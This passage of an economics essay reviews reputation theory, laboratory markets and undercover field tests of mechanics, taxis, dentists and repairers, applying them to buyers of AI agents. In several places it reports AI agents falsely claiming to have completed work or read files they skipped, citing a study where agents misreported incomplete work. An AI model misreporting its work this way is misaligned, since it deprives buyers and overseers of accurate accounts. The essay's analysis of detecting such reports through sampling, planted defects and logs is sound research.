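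Motorists can work this out too, so nobody hires the mechanic after 99 replacements. The mechanic then has reason to avoid the 99th replacement, so nobody hires them after 98 either, and so on back to the first motorist. The market can collapse even if motorists initially think dishonesty is very unlikely. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) proves this simplified version, in which motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that condition, they may hire occasionally, but the honest mechanic's average profit still approaches zero as future business becomes more important.

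An agent's admitted failures could have the same effect as the engine replacements. Incapable agents fail often, so after several admitted failures in a row, even a capable agent looks incapable. Its developer would then gain from claiming success on the next job, whether or not the agent succeeded. The mechanic at least dislikes doing the wrong repair, whereas a false report harms the developer only if somebody detects it.

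Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, find that the collapse happens only if customers can stay away and the seller's good work can always be mistaken for a sign of dishonesty. Telling customers how earlier repairs turned out prevents it only if the information is perfectly accurate. The collapse also does not happen if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic will always do the right repair, whatever the effect on business.

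Each motorist also comes only once, so none has a reason to risk a bad repair to help later motorists learn about the mechanic. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-run objectives, as a company that orders hundreds of reviews might.

### How buyers could reward honesty

Large buyers are well placed to make honesty profitable. Suppose a company's future business is worth 1,000 to a developer. The company knows that some jobs fail, so it leaves after only 2% of admitted failures, but it would leave after 60% of detected false reports. If the extra payment for a claimed success is 10 and there is no penalty, honesty is more profitable when the chance of detecting a false report is above (20 + 10)/600, or 5%. The company could achieve that by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of slightly more than one job in twenty, provided that the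 checks always expose a false report. The threshold is this low mainly because the company tolerates admitted failures. If it left after 20% of them, the threshold would be 35%.

Small buyers can share what they learn. In the threshold model, suppose a public complaint about a false report also drives away two other customers worth 100 each. This is equivalent to a penalty of 200 and lowers the threshold from 1/2 to about 0.12. But buyers also complain about agents that fail. If a review of an admitted failure drove away one other customer, the threshold would return to 1/2. Shared reviews therefore help only if readers judge a false report of completion much more harshly than an admitted failure.

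Some theory is more optimistic about reviews. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) finds that accurate and complete public reputations let customers identify the more capable experts, after which the less capable cannot compete. But that result concerns experts' ability rather than their honesty, and buyers who never discover a false report cannot mention it in a review. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002), writing about eBay, also point out that online sellers could build a good reputation quickly and then exploit it by cheating.

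The threat of exposure should most affect developers that buyers already trust. Wolitzky describes a model where customers learn about poor quality through occasional breakdowns. Firms with good reputations invest in quality because they have much to lose from a breakdown, while firms with poor reputations do not. In *The Reputation Trap*, Levine (2021) similarly finds that a seller with a bad reputation may sensibly decide not to improve it, because too few people would find out. An unknown developer with unusually honest agents could face the same problem.

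Such a developer would need a way to signal honesty that competitors could not easily copy. In the one-off market for verifiable code reviews, prices with equal margins provide that signal, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) predicts that sellers who don't set such prices will lose their customers.

A developer could promise to compensate buyers for every false completion report they can prove. If the compensation were 300 and buyers proved one in ten false reports, each false report would cost the developer an average of 30. That would be enough to make honesty more profitable in the example with an extra payment of 10. A developer whose agents never made false reports would pay nothing. The promise might be expensive for today's developers, though, given how often the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested misreported incomplete work.

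## Laboratory experiments with human sellers

Most of the models so far assume that sellers care only about money and that buyers understand the sellers' incentives. Economists test such models by paying people to act as buyers and sellers. The experimenter sets every cost and changes one rule at a time, so any change in behaviour is probably due to that rule. Researchers can rarely isolate a cause this way using records from real garages or software companies.

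### How a laboratory market runs

Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment on credence goods, with 936 undergraduates. It used the same costs and values as the code review example, where thorough work costs 6 points, cheap work costs 2 and a solved problem is worth 10. Anyone who did not trade in a round received 1.6 points.

Four buyers and four sellers sit at computers and keep their roles for 16 rounds. Each round follows the steps of the theoretical model, from the posted prices to the final charge.

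At the end of the round, the buyer sees only what they earned. Suppose the prices were 4 for the cheap work and 8 for the thorough work. A buyer who loses 8 knows that the seller did the cheap work on a big problem and charged for the thorough work. A buyer who earns 2 knows that the problem is solved, but not whether the seller did the thorough work they paid for.

When a laboratory seller charges for thorough work, that amounts to claiming to have done it. If the claim is false, buyers always find out if they had a big problem and never if they had a small one. Economists count the undiscovered case as overcharging. It is the closer match to an AI agent that reports checking files it skipped, when those files turn out to contain no defects.

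The stakes were small. A seller who skipped the thorough work saved four points, worth one euro, and participants earned an average of 14 euros in an hour and a half. The participants were also students. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2014), described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, professional car mechanics were significantly more prone than other participants to supply unnecessary services.

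A larger limitation for AI agents is that sellers in these experiments can always solve the customer's problem by paying for the thorough work, so they never have to choose between admitting a failure and hiding it. The experiments can therefore show whether competition discourages false claims, but not whether it also leads customers to leave sellers who admit failure.

### Sixteen versions of the same market

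Dulleck and colleagues switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off in every combination. With reputation, sellers kept the same identity throughout, so buyers knew their own history with each one but not other buyers'. With competition, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose a seller; otherwise, the computer assigned them one.

The table shows undertreatment as a percentage of customers with big problems, and overcharging as a percentage of customers with small problems who received the cheap service from a seller with two different prices. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved. A dash means the rules made that kind of cheating impossible.

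| Safeguard | Seller | Trade | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Assigned, anonymous | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| None | Assigned, recognisable | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| None | Chosen, anonymous | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| None | Chosen, recognisable | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Liability | Assigned, anonymous | 82% | – | 75% | 84% |
| Liability | Assigned, recognisable | 76% | – | 70% | 72% |
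| Liability | Chosen, anonymous | 99% | – | 70% | 92% |
| Liability | Chosen, recognisable | 98% | – | 66% | 96% |
| Verifiability | Assigned, anonymous | 50% | 60% | – | 16% |
| Verifiability | Assigned, recognisable | 60% | 38% | – | 30% |
| Verifiability | Chosen, anonymous | 88% | 53% | – | 34% |
| Verifiability | Chosen, recognisable | 93% | 36% | – | 46% |
| Both | Assigned, anonymous | 82% | – | – | 81% |
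| Both | Assigned, recognisable | 76% | – | – | 71% |
| Both | Chosen, anonymous | 98% | – | – | 88% |
| Both | Chosen, recognisable | 99% | – | – | 93% |

Liability worked roughly as predicted, with efficiency between 71% and 96%. Verifiability should have led to full efficiency, but with assigned, anonymous sellers the market did no better than with no safeguard.

Only about 4% of the prices sellers posted had the equal margins that should keep sellers honest under verifiability. The most common prices were 6 for cheap work and 8 for thorough work. These prices split the gains equally between buyer and seller if the seller is honest, but they give the seller a margin of 4 on cheap work and only 2 on thorough work.

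Equal margins did not guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, sellers gave 38% of customers with small problems a thorough service they did not need. The seller earned 2 either way, while the customer earned 6 from the right service and 2 from the unnecessary one. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to some sellers' dislike of earning less than their customers. A company that sells thousands of reviews is less likely to envy its customers, so verifiability might work better for AI agents than it did for students.

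The prediction for the market without any safeguard was that no one would trade, but buyers bought 45% of the time. More than a quarter of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds, and about as many always did the cheap work and charged for the thorough work. Buyers earned 1.00 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received for not buying.

Buyers were less likely to buy again after they caught a seller cheating. In the markets with assigned, anonymous sellers and no liability, 57% of buyers bought again in the round after a seller solved their problem, compared with 32% after undertreatment. But buyers could not tell which seller had cheated them, so honest sellers lost business too.

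Without safeguards, letting buyers choose among competing sellers increased trade and lowered prices but did not make sellers more honest. The average accepted price for thorough work fell from 7.28 to 5.73. Undertreatment was 73% with competition and 53% without it, but there were only six competitive markets and the difference was not statistically significant.

The market where buyers could both choose and recognise sellers is the most direct test of the argument for switching. Sellers there undertreated 64% of customers with big problems, and efficiency was 14%. In theory, the market could have worked well for the first nine rounds, with sellers charging 5 and doing proper work because satisfied customers would return. Buyers chose a seller with the lowest price for thorough work 64% of the time, only slightly less than the 68% when sellers were anonymous.

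Letting buyers choose and recognise sellers did help when they could verify the work, reducing undertreatment from 60% to 36% and raising efficiency from 16% to 46%. Among the markets without liability, only those with both competition and verifiability left buyers better off than if they had stayed out. So a trustworthy log of an agent's work may have little effect by itself but make switching between agents more effective.

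Overcharging was common wherever the rules allowed it. Under liability, neither competition nor reputation changed the rate of overcharging significantly. Without safeguards, the rate fell from 88% to 62% when buyers could recognise sellers, even though no buyer could prove any particular overcharge. This is possibly because only half of all problems are big, so a buyer who always pays the same seller the higher price will eventually become suspicious.

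### Free prices and fixed prices

In all these markets, sellers set their own prices. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, tested whether price competition was why reputation did not work. Their 2013 working paper describes the experiment in detail. The main part had 256 participants and used the same costs and values, with no liability or verifiability. Buyers could always choose among four recognisable sellers.

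In half of the markets, sellers set their own prices. In the other half, the experimenters fixed prices at 4 and 8 for the first nine rounds. Some buyers saw only their own past dealings with each seller (private histories), while others also saw how each seller had treated the other buyers (public histories). The results for the first nine rounds were as follows.

| Prices | Histories | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
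|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Private | 31% | 71% | 70% |
| Fixed | Public | 24% | 41% | 84% |
| Set by sellers | Private | 58% | 78% | 59% |
| Set by sellers | Public | 63% | 87% | 63% |

(These efficiency figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Mimra and colleagues count from the worst possible outcome and Dulleck and colleagues count from no trade.)

Undertreatment was about twice as common when sellers set their own prices as when prices were fixed. Buyers could leave a dishonest seller under either system, but sellers who set their own prices could win them back by charging less. Sellers asked an average of 7.30 for thorough work before they first undertreated a customer, and 6.04 afterwards. Buyers were significantly more likely to return to a seller who had undertreated them than they were under fixed prices.

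The price cuts also made honest work less profitable. When sellers set prices, buyers paid an average of 5.38 with private histories and 5.15 with public ones. Both averages were below the 6 that thorough work cost, which is the situation Klein and Leffler warned about.

Making sellers' histories public did not significantly change undertreatment under either system. When sellers set prices, overcharging was somewhat more common with public histories, though the evidence for this is weak. Mimra and colleagues suggest that price competition intensified because buyers could see what everyone else had paid, and that sellers made up for the lower prices by overcharging.

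With fixed prices, public histories seemed to make bills more honest. Overcharging was 41% with them and 71% without them. This difference was also only weakly significant, and it disappeared when the experimenters lowered the prices to 3 and 7, which halved the profit on honest work from 2 to 1. Undertreatment stayed at about 30% at the lower prices. Sellers may therefore need a larger profit to be honest about work that buyers cannot check than to do work that buyers will notice.

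Fixed prices do not help in every market. In an earlier experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, which Mimra and colleagues discuss, buyers could not recognise sellers, and the market was more efficient when sellers set their own prices. A guaranteed profit gives a seller no reason to do better work if buyers cannot choose to return.

The good behaviour under fixed prices also did not last. Undertreatment averaged 23% in the first eight rounds and 87% in the last seven. The experimenters had by then cut the price of thorough work to 3, half its cost, which would explain much of the increase. But sellers began to undertreat more in the ninth round, when the price was still 8. They knew the game would end after round 16, whereas an AI developer normally expects to stay in business, so the effect of reputation may last longer in the real market.

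### Where competition almost removed the problem

The strongest experimental evidence for competition comes from *Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012). In its trust game, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller, who can then reward that trust with high quality or exploit it. When sellers were anonymous, buyers rightly did not trust them. Making sellers recognisable quadrupled efficiency, but only to a third of the maximum. Showing buyers every seller's full history did not increase efficiency further. Competition combined with a little information about sellers almost completely removed the trust problem.

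Dulleck and colleagues point out that their market without safeguards becomes the trust game if every buyer needs thorough work, because cheap work then always fails and the buyer always notices. In the credence-goods market, a seller who does cheap work for everyone disappoints only half of the customers, and the rest have no reason to leave. For an AI agent, repairing a program that the buyer can test immediately is closer to the trust game, while reviewing files is closer to the credence-goods market, except that buyers may discover far fewer than half of the agent's shortcuts.

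The trust game also had no price competition. Huck, Lünser and Tyran added it in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*. Buyers were still better off than with a monopolist, but the market was less efficient than with fixed prices because buyers paid too little attention to sellers' reputations. Mimra and colleagues found a gap between fixed and free prices about twice as large in their credence-goods market. Price competition may therefore do more harm when buyers sometimes fail to notice cheating, although the two games also differ in other ways.

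Gratitude may also explain some of the sellers' honesty in the trust game. Mimra and colleagues note that sellers earned a significant amount simply because a buyer chose them. In the standard version, sellers with many customers provided low quality less often than those with few, but they did so more often in a variant that paid sellers this amount whether or not anyone chose them. If gratitude explains part of the result, the result is weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to the threat of losing customers.

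### Ratings and reputation for skill

Many buyers of AI agents have no past dealings to judge by, so they must rely on other people's opinions. *The Value of Rating Systems in Credence Goods Markets* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, 2025) tested five-star ratings with buyers who could recognise sellers from earlier rounds and with buyers who could not. Ratings significantly improved the market and were a good substitute for personal experience. Having both was no better than having one, mainly because either alone made the market highly efficient.

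This helps explain why public histories added little in the other two experiments, where buyers could already recognise sellers. Ratings should be most useful to someone choosing an agent for the first time.

In Angerer's (2023) registered plan for a version of the ratings experiment, buyers choose among four sellers, see their earnings and can then award stars. Average ratings appear from the fifth round. The price of thorough work seems to be fixed at 8, so sellers probably cannot offset a bad rating by charging less, unlike in the markets with free prices. Buyers cannot mark a seller down for a particular act of overcharging because they do not know it happened. Overcharging does not lower the plan's measure of efficiency either, so a highly efficient market could still contain many false claims about the work.

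Reputation could also backfire, as it does in Ely and Välimäki's model of a mechanic who avoids necessary engine replacements. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) tested a similar situation, with some experts whose interests matched the customer's and others whose did not. According to Mimra and colleagues, experts always earned more when customers could see their past actions, even where theory predicted this might hurt them.

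But reputation does affect how experts try to appear competent. In two online experiments with uncertain diagnoses, Erlei and Meub (2024) offered experts an algorithmic decision aid. More able experts were significantly less likely than less able ones to invest in the aid when they could build a reputation, but there was no difference when they could not.

### Second opinions

In *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) studied experts who could sell customers a more expensive treatment than they needed. Allowing customers to pay for a second opinion significantly reduced this overtreatment. An earlier version of the study adds that the savings on unnecessary treatment exceeded the extra cost of searching. When second opinions were cheaper, customers sought significantly more of them, but overtreatment did not fall further.

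*On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with computer repairers, in which revealing another expert's opinion neither increased the rate of successful repairs nor lowered the average price. Cheaper second opinions might therefore not make sellers of AI agents more honest, although the experiment dealt with unnecessary work rather than skipped work.

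## Undercover tests of mechanics, taxi drivers, dentists and computer repairers

Most sellers in laboratory markets are students who know they are in a study. To see how working sellers behave, economists send testers who pose as ordinary customers. The economists prepare a problem whose solution they know, such as a loose cable in a car, and have the testers take it to many sellers. They compare what the problem needed with what each seller did and charged for. Smyth and colleagues used much the same method on AI agents when they planted defects in a payments service.

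The problem the researchers choose determines which frauds they can find. A patient with healthy teeth can expose overtreatment but not undertreatment, because the patient needs no treatment. Researchers tend to choose faults that any competent seller should recognise, so that a wrong answer is less likely to be an innocent mistake.

Researchers can randomly vary the story that testers tell each seller, which isolates the effect of that one change, as in a laboratory experiment. But they cannot change how many competitors a garage has, so field evidence on local competition comes from comparing sellers in different places, which may also differ in other ways.

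### Missed faults and the promise of repeat business

In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), the economist Henry Schneider tested whether mechanics do better work for customers they expect to see again. The study covers 91 garage visits and is described in Kerschbamer and Sutter's (2017) survey of experiments on credence goods. To pose as a one-time customer, the tester said he was moving away and left packing boxes visible in the back of the car. To pose as a repeat customer, he gave an address near the garage and said he wanted a regular mechanic. The car had a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing taillight, and he asked for a thorough inspection.

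Garages missed at least one of these faults on about 80% of visits and made completely unnecessary repairs on about 30%. A New York Times column quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Quelle Surprise! Experts Give Self-Serving Diagnoses* (2007) describes 40 visits that Schneider made himself. Mechanics at 27 garages found the loose cable that sometimes kept the car from starting. Only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car plainly did not need, such as a new battery or starter motor.

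The low coolant is the closest match to an AI agent's unfinished work, because a customer who drives away with it doesn't know that the garage skipped a check. Garages found the fault that caused an obvious starting problem 68% of the time and the low coolant, which had no symptom, 28% of the time. This difference does not prove that they neglected what the customer couldn't see, since Schneider had also told them about the starting problem.

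The promise of repeat business did not significantly change the faults garages found, the repairs they recommended or the prices they quoted for repairs. It affected only the diagnosis fee, which averaged $37.70 for repeat customers and $59.75 for one-time customers. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Schneider's explanation is that customers can see the fee more easily than the quality of the work, so mechanics who wanted the customer back offered a lower fee instead of a better inspection.

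The comparison may rest on few visits, though. The other 51 visits probably come from a test by the Automobile Protection Association, a Canadian consumer group, which used a van with a single fault. If only Schneider's own 40 visits compared the two kinds of customer, there were about 20 of each. With groups that small, a hypothetical gap between missing faults on 90% of visits by one-time customers and 70% of visits by repeat customers could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence that undertreatment is common than that reputation has no effect on it.

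The association's own report, reprinted in Auto Service World's *Required Reading* (2003), describes a very easy test: the van's only fault was a loose battery cable. Of the 51 garages, 25 tightened the cable without charging for unnecessary work, 11 failed to fix it and 15 charged for work the van didn't need. One garage found the loose connection and forgot to tighten it. Another charged $1,240, mostly for replacing parts that were new or in very good condition. It refunded the money after the association proved the repairs unnecessary, which most customers could not have done.

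Former employees of one chain told the association that many of its shops paid mechanics a bonus for finishing a job in less time than the customer paid for. The bonus rewards efficient mechanics, but also those who skip part of the job.

### Competition among German garages

Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, studied local competition using undercover tests of garages by the ADAC, Germany's largest automobile club. The club had prepared members' cars with five faults, including low coolant, a loose exhaust and a badly aimed headlight, and sent them to garages for a routine inspection. Carmakers' inspection guidelines list all five faults. The study covers 134 garages that the club tested in 2006 and from 2008 to 2010, all of which had to publish their accounts.

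Six garages, or 4.5%, billed for a repair they had not done. Of the frauds in these field studies, this is the most similar to a false completion report. Schneider found a similar rate, three cases in 51 visits, with an average overcharge of $32. The German figure is a minimum, because the test could not detect a garage that did a cheap repair and billed for a more expensive one.

Rasch and Waibel added data on each garage's surroundings and finances. They measured competition by the number of garages within ten kilometres, and financial distress by whether a firm's debts exceeded its assets. They used distance from a motorway to measure reputation, because tow trucks usually take broken-down cars to the nearest garage, so a garage near a motorway serves more customers who will never return. They measured competence by how many of the five faults the garage found.

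| Characteristic | The 6 garages that overcharged | The 128 that did not | Estimated effect on the chance of overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| More local competitors than the median | 17% | 52% | Down 7.8 percentage points |
| Debts greater than assets | 50% | 12% | Up 11.4 points |
| Within 1.5 km of a motorway | 50% | 27% | Up 7.7 points |
| Average faults found, out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | Down 4.1 points per extra fault found |

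The last column gives regression estimates of the effect of each characteristic, holding the other three constant. All four are statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasch and Waibel's published version (2018) presents competition as the main result and treats the other three as controls. Their explanation is that customers with many garages nearby can get a second opinion more easily, so a garage that exaggerates a diagnosis is more likely to lose the sale.

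All of this depends on six garages, five with fewer competitors than the median and one with more. If competition had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. The regression gives a stronger result partly because garages near motorways also tended to have more competitors, so the regression has to separate two opposing influences using the same six cases.

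The design also cannot rule out other explanations. Rasch and Waibel argue that garages did not choose their locations with cheating in mind, because the garages that overcharged were 20 years old on average and zoning rules limit where a garage can open. But customers in areas with many garages may differ from customers elsewhere, for instance in their knowledge of cars, and the sample was too small to allow for regional differences. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that competition reduces false billing.

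The evidence on reputation is weaker. The difference between garages near motorways and the rest is significant only in the regression. It lost significance there too when Rasch and Waibel added 25 garages from one chain, although they then had to leave out the garages' finances. Motorway customers may also be easier to cheat for reasons unrelated to reputation, such as being stranded far from home.

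Under Klein and Leffler's theory, financial distress could raise overcharging because a firm close to bankruptcy has little future business to lose. Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that intense competition may push garages into distress. Competition would then reduce fraud by giving customers alternatives but also increase it by making sellers desperate. A price war that left AI developers short of money could have the same two effects. Spare capacity may matter too, since garages in Schneider's study were more likely to recommend a repair when they had more room for extra work.

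Rasch and Waibel suggest that competent garages cheat less because their costs are lower, so they lose more when a customer rejects an exaggerated diagnosis. But the number of faults a garage finds may measure effort as well as competence. A garage that rushed its inspection would find fewer faults and might also bill for checks or repairs it had skipped. One of the six overcharging garages found only one of the five faults.

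The missed faults are the study's best evidence on undertreatment. Garages found an average of 4.24 faults and missed about 15%. The number of faults found had a correlation of −0.03 with local competition and 0.09 with being near a motorway. Neither is distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The data link competition to fewer false bills, but they show no clear link between competition and how thoroughly garages inspected the car.

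German garages also missed far fewer faults than the ones Schneider visited. This may be because the German mechanics had a checklist that named every fault, whereas Schneider asked only for a thorough inspection, but the tests also differed in many other ways. Similarly, an AI agent might do more complete work if the buyer gives it a list of checks instead of asking for a general review.

### Customers who seem unlikely to check

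Competition can discipline sellers only if they think customers might notice cheating. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues tested how much this matters in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), using 348 taxi rides in Athens. Three testers took separate taxis along the same route at almost the same time. The first named the destination in Greek. The second also spoke Greek but added that they did not know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. GPS recorders showed each driver's route and the correct fare.

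Both passengers who said they did not know the city got significantly longer detours than the local one, adding roughly 5% to the distance. Drivers took equally long detours with Greek and foreign visitors, but they overcharged 23% of foreigners and 6% of Greek passengers. Fares are the same throughout Greece, so a Greek visitor would probably know the rules and a foreigner might not. Overcharged passengers paid about a quarter too much, or around €3, while the average detour cost less than €1.

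Because the rides differed mainly in what passengers said, this is strong evidence that sellers cheat more when they think a customer cannot check, though some drivers may simply have been more willing to cheat foreigners. Many drivers were also honest without any market incentive. Athens has about 14,000 taxi drivers, so a driver had almost no chance of meeting the same passenger again, yet 77% of foreigners received a correct bill.

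Customers are also less likely to check a bill that someone else will pay. In a follow-up with 400 rides, passengers asked for a receipt, and some added that their employer would reimburse them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that drivers overcharged 37% of the passengers who mentioned an employer and 20% of the others, while detours did not differ between the two groups.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) found a larger effect among computer repairers. Their testers took computers with a faulty memory module to 61 repair shops, about a quarter of all those in Austria. The fault produced a clear error message, so any professional should have recognised it. The testers always said they needed a bill, and at some shops, chosen at random, they added that it was for an insurance company.

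The average repair price was €70 without insurance and €129 with it. The researchers had their university's IT department inspect each computer and compare the repair with the bill. About a third of the increase came from unnecessary parts and services, which shops supplied only to insured customers. The other two thirds came from labor charges, because shops billed insured customers for about 30 more minutes of work. The repair took only 10 to 15 minutes, so most of that extra time was probably fictitious.

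An employee who orders work from an AI agent on a company account is in a similar position to these insured customers. The employee has little reason to question the bill or look for a cheaper agent, even if switching is easy.

Three of the 61 shops said the computer could not be repaired, although the fault was simple to fix. Buyers who learn to trust admitted failures therefore face another, smaller risk that a seller may falsely report failure to avoid doing the work.

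### Second opinions, self-diagnosis and ratings

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one patient who needed no dental treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty of them, or 27.8%, recommended treatment anyway. Dentists did this significantly more often when the patient appeared to have low socioeconomic status.

The patient told some dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists give free advice, and was waiting for a reply. This threat of a second opinion barely changed the rate of unnecessary recommendations, which was 27% with it and 29% without. The number of other dentists within 500 metres had no effect either. These results contrast with those from the German garages, but the two studies examine different frauds. A bill for a repair that never took place is false, whereas a dentist can defend an unnecessary filling as a matter of judgement. An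 AI agent's statement that it read every file is more like the repair bill, provided that somebody keeps a log to check it against.

The computer repairers in the study by Bindra and colleagues did not respond to second opinions either. A possible reason, according to *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023), is that every visit takes time and often involves a fee, so a seller who learns that a customer has already been elsewhere may conclude that the customer is likely to accept the next offer.

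Anagol and colleagues (2017) got a slightly more hopeful result in an undercover study of life insurance agents in India. Agents recommended a suitable product as rarely as 5% of the time. Telling an agent what a competitor had recommended made no difference overall, but advice improved when the competitor's recommendation was poor. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer caution that the second agent may just have offered something other than the product the customer seemed to have rejected, rather than trying to show greater competence.

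Customers can also try to diagnose the problem themselves. Kerschbamer and colleagues (2023) loosened the memory modules in 12 identical laptops and sent them to repair shops in five German cities. The correct repair was to push the modules back into place, which needed no new parts. The laptops beeped, and customers could look up the sound online. One website listed a memory problem as the most likely cause and a main board problem as the second most likely.

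Some customers emailed a diagnosis, and others gave a price limit that matched one. Mentioning the correct cause did not reduce the average price much, while mentioning a wrong one increased it substantially. A low price limit saved customers little, and a high one more than doubled the price. The researchers assigned these messages at random, so the messages very probably caused the differences. A customer who looks up a fault cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right, and so does better, on average, not to mention it. Buyers who tell an AI agent how large they expect a job to be could run a similar risk if the developer charges for the work done.

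Ratings were more useful, because shops with better online ratings charged less for the same repair in the second part of the study. Customers commented mostly on friendliness and whether the repair worked, and less often on price. They could not tell whether they had been overcharged, but the shops that did well on friendliness and repairs also tended to be more honest about what they charged.

This held only for reviews that the rating site Yelp considered reliable. Shops with more positive ratings in the reviews Yelp did not recommend charged higher prices, possibly because some had faked their praise. The researchers also did not assign ratings at random, so the study shows that ratings can help customers find fairer shops, but not that fear of bad ratings makes shops fairer. It also measures prices for a repair that customers could test by switching on the laptop, rather than for an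 inspection, where they might never notice what was skipped.

### How often the customer returns

Customers in these markets seldom return to the same seller. Most drivers need a garage a few times a year, and few people have a computer repaired even that often. Even Schneider's repeat customer was a stranger who promised occasional visits, and the mechanic may not have believed him. A company that gives an agent work every day can withdraw far more business. These studies therefore probably underestimate how much reputation could matter to an AI developer with large, regular customers.

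A buyer who uses a service often also has more chances to catch skipped work, but only if some of it becomes visible. Schneider had to loosen a cable and drain coolant before each visit to a mechanic. A company can test an AI agent much more easily by planting known defects in copies of its own files and asking the agent to review them.

If an agent opens 175 of 221 files, chosen more or less at random, and reports that it read them all, a single planted defect has a 21% chance of being in an unopened file. With four defects in separate files, the chance that at least one is in an unopened file rises to 61%. If the agent misses a defect, the company can check the log to see whether it opened that file, since the miss alone would not prove the report false.

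## Records from markets where customers want a favourable report

In some markets, the customer wants a favourable report whether or not it is true, and can go to a rival after an unfavourable one. A motorist loses money when a garage skips part of a repair, but usually gains when it skips part of an emissions test, because the car passes and other people breathe the pollution. Records from these markets cover far more transactions than laboratory experiments or undercover tests, but they rarely show which reports were false, so researchers usually have to infer this from patterns.

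### Emissions tests in California

Most drivers in California need an emissions certificate every two years, and private garages test the cars. Garages also do repairs, so they can profit from failing a car. Inspectors can influence the result, for example by warming up the engine to lower its emissions or by being lenient when they check the equipment under the bonnet.

*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that the market generally led inspectors to help cars pass. State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no consequences for the drivers. According to Hubbard's follow-up study, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, private inspectors cut the share of cars that failed from about 40% to about 20%. The only exception to this leniency was newer cars at new-car dealers, where a warranty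 covered emissions repairs. Owners with a warranty lose little when their car fails, so inspectors seem to have helped only the customers who would have had to pay for repairs.

The follow-up study found that drivers return more often to a firm that has passed their car. It examines 7,519 cars tested at 29 neighbouring firms in Fresno in 1992, and matches about a third of them to tests two years earlier. Drivers also avoided firms that failed many other people's cars, even though regulators had prevented publication of the failure rates. The study estimates that an independent garage that failed one more car a month would eventually lose five to six tests a month. It attributes this sensitivity to low switching costs and to drivers' scepticism about even the garages they chose. It suggests that easier switching and more sceptical customers could improve other markets for expert advice, such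 as health care. The findings support the idea that easy switching makes sellers serve their customers, but in this market customers wanted their cars to pass.

### More competitors in New York

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, tested whether vehicle inspectors are more lenient when they have more competitors. They analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so facilities could not compete on price. But most also did repairs, which were worth much more. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year. Failing a car put this business at risk, because it made the owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

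The test reads the car's computer, which stores a code when it detects a fault. A mechanic can erase the codes just before the test. This also resets several indicators that show whether the car has been driven enough for the computer to check for faults. A car fails if too many of these indicators are unset, but the rules allow one or two.

Facilities had an average of 1.6 competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional competitor was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after adjusting for the area and the car's mileage, age, make and model. The effect looks tiny partly because 93% of cars passed anyway. Of every 100,000 cars, about 7,000 failed, and one more competitor would have let 70 to 90 of those pass, or roughly one in 100. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until there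 were about six.

Bennett and colleagues did not examine the cars, so the higher pass rates could have another cause, such as mechanics in busy areas learning tricks from one another. The researchers therefore checked whether the effect was larger where competition should matter more. The table gives the change in the pass rate for each additional facility nearby, calculated from their estimates.

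| Group | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Facilities open to the public | +0.09 |
| Facilities that test only their own fleet | −0.82 |
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Established facilities | +0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not distinguishable from 0) |

Fleet facilities belong to organisations such as police departments and do not compete for customers. Fleet facilities in busy areas passed fewer cars, but they should have passed more if mechanics there knew more tricks. Competition does not explain the difference either, so fleets in busy areas probably differ in some other way.

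Cars built before 2001 can pass with two unset indicators and newer ones with only one, so erasing the codes is less effective on newer cars. Competition raised the pass rate only for older cars. This is good evidence of manipulation, although older cars also need more repairs, which gives garages another reason to please the owners of those cars.

New facilities responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. But with no competitors nearby, their pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than established facilities', and on these estimates it was higher only when they had at least five. New facilities had to win customers quickly, since about three quarters of them closed within two years, and they could not attract them with discounts. A new AI developer can cut its prices, so it may depend less on favourable reports to attract buyers.

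Luxury-car owners were less likely to switch facilities, and competition had no clear effect on their cars' test results. As with the Californian cars under warranty, inspectors seem to have been lenient mainly when they might lose a customer by failing the car.

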